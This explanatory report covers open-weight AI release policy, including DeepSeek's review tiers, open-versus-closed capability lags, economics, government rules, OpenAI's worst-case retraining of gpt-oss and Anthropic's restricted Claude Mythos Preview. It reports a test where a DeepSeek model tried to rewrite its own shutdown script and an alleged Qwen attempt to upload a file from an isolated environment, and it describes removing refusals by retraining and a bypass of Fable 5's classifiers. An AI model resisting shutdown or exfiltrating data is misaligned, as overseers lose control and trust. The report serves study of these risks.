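On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that makes it harder for the company to release its most capable models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will now approve a model's weights separately from its hosted service. It will compare each model with the best open and closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The result in each area determines what DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights:

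- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, the standard procedure applies.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but trails the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without the filters of its hosted service, and get its ethics committee's approval.
- If it matches or beats the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document that the remaining danger is well below its "red lines".

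These thresholds depend on how capable competitors' models are. If Alibaba published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop into a less demanding tier without becoming any safer. The strictest rules apply only if DeepSeek catches up with the best closed models in some area, so the policy may not hold back many releases in the near future.

DeepSeek can change its published policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, model, product and other teams. 刘 doubts that such policies will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has promised to explain in each model's documentation why it published the weights, but not to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. It also reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, though the reported terms do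 not oblige it to publish a model that passes review.

### How far open models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare the best open and closed models over time. In May 2026 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

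Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so a lag estimated from any single model is very rough. An average over several releases is more reliable.

The latest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Raschka's method differs from Epoch AI's, so the drop from four months to three does not prove that open models are catching up.

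The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. In August the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models on long tasks. It used data from METR, which estimates how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the length of task models could handle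 was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile, since Epoch AI's broader measure had recently shown the gap widening slightly.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set of benchmarks can compare models fairly over several years. All these estimates also leave out any stronger models that closed labs use internally but haven't released.

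### What researchers can and cannot study

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. A test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, gives the second claim some support. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Someone who could test only the filtered service would have seen the lower figure. Researchers can also look inside an open-weight model and train it further to see what changes, without asking the developer's permission.

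People who download published weights rarely get what they would need to rebuild the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without it, outsiders have trouble interpreting these models' exam scores, as they did with GPT-4's, because they can't check whether the exam questions were in the training data.

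Some developers share more than DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral do. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, and Nvidia publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models. The three companies could do this too, though it might expose them to copyright claims and would help competitors copy their methods. Their current releases are therefore useful to scientists for studying finished models, but much less useful for reproducing them.

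### Customers' control over data and costs

A company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send confidential documents to the developer, and it can keep using a version it has tested even after the developer replaces it. These advantages matter to a hospital or a bank, but running a model locally doesn't keep data private if the model can act on the internet. Stan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere alleged that an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, so it had a reason to publicise the result, but a careful customer would restrict the model's network access anyway.

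Running a large model is also expensive. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, the most common answer. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Customers without much engineering skill are usually better off renting an open model from a hosting company. They still benefit from the published weights, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

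Many developers seem to find open-weight models attractive. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models, measured by text processed, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

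Mozilla's survey, which covers more than one service, found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe. State-owned China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) uses downloads, another common measure. Downloads are a poor guide to how much a model is used, because one company may download a model hundreds of times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy.

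### Who pays for training

Competition among hosts benefits customers but can keep the developer from recovering its training costs. Suppose a lab spends $500 million training a model that costs $1 to run for every million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Other hosts, which have no training costs to recover, download the weights and charge $1.20. If the lab has to match that price, it must sell 2.5 quadrillion tokens to recover the $500 million. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a large host of open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. The lab would need about two months of Fireworks' entire traffic to break even, and a rival might publish a better model before then.

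DeepSeek has so far avoided this trap. On 16 August 2026 it raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that DeepSeek's revenue more than doubled in a few months, partly because of the increase. Customers could have switched to other hosts, but DeepSeek's software probably ran its models far more cheaply than those hosts' software did. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models, was as high as 90%.

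In October DeepSeek published that software too. Other hosts can now use it to cut prices or raise margins, so DeepSeek gave away much of what had protected its income. This is good evidence that it values openness for more than publicity, although the $7 billion it raised in June probably made the decision easier.

Alibaba can also profit from free models because it sells cloud computing, and cheaper models encourage customers to use more of it. A start-up whose only product is a model doesn't have that income. Free releases by a large company could therefore drive out smaller developers and leave fewer competitors in the long run, even though prices fall at first. This has not happened so far, since Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai still publish strong models. But Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max shows that a company can build a following with free models and then withhold the next one.

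Closed labs also have reason to worry. Cloutier and colleagues write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work, but that open models in 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If customers decide that a cheaper model three months behind is good enough, closed labs will have less money for training. Customers would gain now, but progress at the frontier might slow, which people worried about an AI race might not mind.

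### Whether open weights spread power

Supporters of open weights also make a political argument. If a few companies control all capable AI, they can decide who may use it, what it will discuss and how much it costs. A government could pressure those companies to cut off its opponents. Published weights give everyone a fallback that neither the developer nor a government can switch off.

That fallback is more useful to organisations than to individuals. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would take up 1.2 terabytes of memory, 15 times the capacity of an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index of model intelligence, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. An activist with a good computer can run a private assistant, but it won't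 be as capable as the models a large company can buy.

Publishing weights also does not give others the ability to train such models. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and engineers with rare skills, so everyone else depends on a few developers for the next version. Many of the popular open models come from China, so a European company that adopts one may come to depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones. It can keep the old weights, but they lose value as newer models appear.

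Users are probably best protected by having more companies that publish weights, since no single one has to keep its word. Their number is growing. Stanford HAI notes that the Chinese search company Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has published the weights of some of its flagship models. In the United States, the start-up Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, under the Apache licence in autumn 2026, and Meta resumed publishing weights. If Alibaba keeps its largest models closed from now on, users will have other strong models to choose from.

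### How governments have taken sides

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, arguing that start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider and that they suit organisations with sensitive data. It also called for leading open models "founded on American values" to become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models and proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power.

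American policy became less welcoming to Chinese models in 2026. Mozilla writes that over the summer Washington "debated a ban and declined it". In October the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert point out that it's unclear whether the order covers other companies' models trained using DeepSeek's, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models. Private companies can still download DeepSeek's weights, so the order mainly affects those that sell to the government.

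China has also encouraged open-source AI, including in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Free models help Chinese companies win users abroad despite American limits on the chips they can buy. But on 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding large models and other AI technologies to the export control list. According to Brand and Lambert, companies would need approval before sharing frontier models internationally, but open-source technology would be approved automatically.

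Brand and Lambert thought the alarm over this proposal was overblown. DoNews' *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* reported a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone ahead with open releases. Still, once companies have to register each release, the government can more easily refuse one. An official could stop a Chinese lab from publishing even if it had sincerely promised to continue.

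The European Union gives open models a partial exemption from its AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They can skip both if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that the licence cannot require payment or exclude large users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Mistral's licence for Devstral 2 should not, nor would a Qwen licence that took a share of revenue.

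The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Newer models may well exceed it. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 17.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The strongest open models are therefore likely to face the same duties to assess and reduce risks as closed ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore these duties.

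Mistral's history is a reason for lawmakers to be careful with such exemptions. In 2023, it and the French government lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect European open-source developers. In February 2024, less than a month after EU member states approved the Act's text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released a closed flagship model. The final exemption handles this sensibly because it depends on how a developer releases each model, so a company loses it for any model it keeps closed.

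## gpt-oss and Claude Mythos Preview: the safety case for releasing and for withholding

Labs have commercial reasons to publish a model's weights or keep them private, but they usually give safety reasons as well. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after estimating how dangerous a hostile user could make them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, and gave only selected organisations access because it was so good at hacking. In both cases, the main issue was how much the model would add to what attackers could already do.

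### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this addition the marginal risk. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia has the same description. They propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, which an analyst should repeat for each kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
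2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models would add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The answer in the fourth step depends on what the open model is compared with. It may look dangerous compared with a web search, but not compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around.

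Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders had better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which unskilled users can make with open image models and which are hard to stop. A general verdict on open weights would therefore probably be wrong about at least one of these risks. The procedure also leaves out the benefits of publishing and any danger that nobody has thought of yet, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release a model.

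The US government was similarly cautious in 2024. In a July report required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan promoted open models. The evidence behind the 2024 finding is also out of date, because the best models then could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. Another executive order, on 2 June 2026, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and ten days later the government restricted access to two closed models.

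### gpt-oss: estimating the worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and focused its safety tests on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

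In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if attackers retrained it. They assumed a skilled team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, which could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights.

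The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged below "High". On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

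Training the model to hack achieved even less. After the researchers trained it on 264 exercises, its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of those exercises. In simulated networks, every model they tested, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that more hacking practice would not fix.

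OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in any of these fields, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated how dangerous those models already were and overstated the danger gpt-oss would add. But a real attacker might have better data and tools than the researchers used, in which case the study may have understated the danger of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and some results were noisy. The study also covers little of the third and fifth steps of the marginal-risk procedure, because it measures added risk only by test scores and does not estimate how well society could defend itself.

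A comparison with existing models also becomes less reassuring each time a lab repeats it. Suppose five developers each publish a model that scores four points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it. Each can say it added only four points, but together they have added 20. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a test of absolute risk, because a model that crosses it is dangerous however many similar models exist. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued.

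### Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

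Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix software flaws before then. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

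The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. AppSec Adventures (2026) gives AISI's figures in a summary of the same title. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated company had no active defenders or monitoring, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do against a well-defended company.

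In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills that people often confuse, finding a flaw and exploiting it by building something that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

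The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies with similar results. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

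Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for it and then building an attack, so these results don't show that small models could replace Mythos Preview. They suggest that Anthropic's strongest reason for restricting the model was its ability to build attacks. If older models could find most of the flaws, attackers could use those models to find them too, and withholding Mythos Preview would not have kept the flaws secret.

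### The public version and the June recall

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering existing safeguards insufficient to offering a public version.

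Fable 5 runs with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect dangerous requests. If they flag one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless work, but said more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. Outside testers competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Approved defenders could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

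Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the demonstration. This supports Anthropic's view that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, though the company had a strong incentive to look for such evidence because it wanted to restore its main product. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted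 the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Comparing the two decisions

The table applies the six steps to what people knew around the time of each decision, with Epoch AI's later findings added for Mythos Preview.

| Step | gpt-oss | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A skilled team retrains the weights for biology or hacking | Attackers use the model to find flaws and break in |
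| Existing risk | Other open models were nearly as capable, and o3 was mostly better | Attackers already had models that found flaws well |
| Existing defences | Mostly outside the study | Security teams and updates, though some flaws had survived for decades |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Small in biology, no clear gain in hacking | Large for building attacks, unclear for finding flaws |
| New defences | The study calls for investment but gives no estimate | Selected defenders can fix flaws first |
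| Main uncertainty | Whether a better attacker could get more out of the weights | Performance against active defenders, and how soon rivals catch up |

A lab could make both decisions by the same rule, publishing models that add little to what attackers already have and restricting those that add a lot. OpenAI published gpt-oss, which was weaker than the best models it sold, while Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of everything else at building attacks. The labs also considered different options, as Anthropic was choosing only between offering its model to selected customers and offering it to all customers.

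In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Glasswing was an attempt to preserve defenders' better access for a while. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders.

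Commercial motives are hard to rule out in either case. OpenAI lost little revenue by releasing gpt-oss because its paid models were better. Anthropic lost two months of general sales of its best model, but it got excellent publicity and ended the restriction as soon as it had a version it could sell widely. Still, the details fit the safety explanation fairly well. OpenAI set a threshold in advance that gpt-oss could have failed, and Anthropic kept limiting access to the less restricted version. In October it divided that access into three tiers that security professionals can apply for. A harder test of the safety explanation would be a lab cancelling an already announced open release because the model failed a study like OpenAI's.

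### What a developer loses when it publishes weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up three kinds of control. The first is the ability to recall the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours of the government's order, but a developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Withholding a model's weights also lets its developer monitor how people use it. Anthropic stores all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread across many requests. The developer of an open model can't see how people use the copies on their own machines, and may learn about misuse only from the victims.

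Third, people can remove an open model's refusals, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most attackers don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can publish an altered copy for anyone to download. Users can also weaken these safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for ordinary work.

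Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, and testing the most dangerous version of a model that an attacker could make. Their advice has some credibility with open developers because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to more users and API customers, and published the weights last. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, but it did so by publishing larger and larger versions. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

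### The replies

One reply is that defenders need these models too, and need to know that nobody can take them away. During the June recall, organisations that relied on Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. Project Glasswing also left out most of the world's defenders. Its partners maintained much of the software that everyone else uses, so a fix in Linux or a major browser would protect many people without access to the model, but it wouldn't protect a company from flaws in software it wrote for itself.

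Another reply is that closed models aren't safe either. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have used some closed developers' retraining services to override safety limits. Competitors can also try to copy a closed model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers, so Fable 5's classifiers are designed to detect this. Thieves might steal the weights, or someone with access might leak them, as happened with the first Llama. If that happened to a Mythos-class model, its developer would lose the same three kinds of control as if it had published the weights, and the public might not find out.

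This reply shows that closed models have their own risks, but it doesn't show that open and closed models are equally risky. Anthropic could block Amazon's technique for every user by adding a classifier, which the developer of an open model can't do.

The most serious objection to withholding a model is that it only delays the problem, because someone else will publish a similar one. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months on individual hacking tasks, though The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a wider gap on full simulated attacks. AISI also cautioned that its estimate of the lag was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Even so, withholding probably gains only months, so it makes most sense if defenders can use that time.

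### Safeguards that survive publication

Developers would have less reason to withhold weights if the safeguards were hard to remove, but most existing ones are not. Developers usually add them at the end of training, after the model has learned the dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best methods for making a finished model forget something withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker.

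Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. A version of the filter that sent suspicious documents to a second check used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

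Later researchers improved on this with smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents was only equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are far larger than these. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. To restore that knowledge in a model with one billion parameters, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

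Some developers of open biology models already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes such models' resistance to tampering as untested.

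There are good reasons not to rely on filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood an attack that took about 17 hours on two chips, which would probably cost under $200 to rent, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget thousands of times larger. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, perhaps because removing half was too little.

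Filtering also suits biology much better than hacking. A developer can remove documents about dangerous viruses and keep a useful general model. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. Even a model trained without hacking manuals will probably be able to attack software if it understands it well enough to repair it.

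### What a few months can buy

Suppose a lab builds a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model to selected defenders, who fix 1,000 flaws a month, and users take two months to install each fix. After some months, a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model. Attackers and all defenders can then use that model, and the number of flaws fixed rises to 3,000 a month. A "flaw-month" is one flaw left open to attackers for one month. All the figures except the range of delays are invented.

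| Months until an equal open model appears | Flaws still open on that day | Total exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the lab publishes the weights itself) | 10,000 | about 36,700 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 500 |

AISI's low estimate of how far open models lag is four months, and Barry's high estimate for hacking is seven. The lag would be eleven months if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models stayed four months behind it. Counting from April 2026, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview in August 2026, November 2026 or March 2027, so defenders may have little left of the time Anthropic gave them by withholding it.

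In this example, withholding the model for four months cuts exposure by nearly half, even though publishing it immediately would have tripled the rate of fixing. Faster installation helps more than a longer delay. If users installed fixes in one month instead of two, exposure with a four-month delay would fall from 20,000 flaw-months to 12,500. Adding a fifth month of delay, with installation still taking two months, would reduce it only to about 16,200.

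The example overstates the benefit of withholding by assuming that attackers have no useful tool until the open model appears. They can already use weaker models, and perhaps get past the safeguards of closed ones. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users who install it late may be in more danger than they were before its release.

Besides searching for flaws, defenders therefore have to decide which ones are most serious, test the fixes, get users to install them quickly, and replace or disconnect equipment that nobody can update. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms might help most here, since people have to check what the model finds.

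A delay of a few months would help much less in biology. Companies that make DNA can start checking orders for dangerous sequences fairly quickly, but passing a law that requires all of them to do it, or building a large stock of vaccines, could take years. If a model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, a four-month delay would leave most of that work unfinished, so developers would have a stronger reason to filter the training data before publishing any weights.
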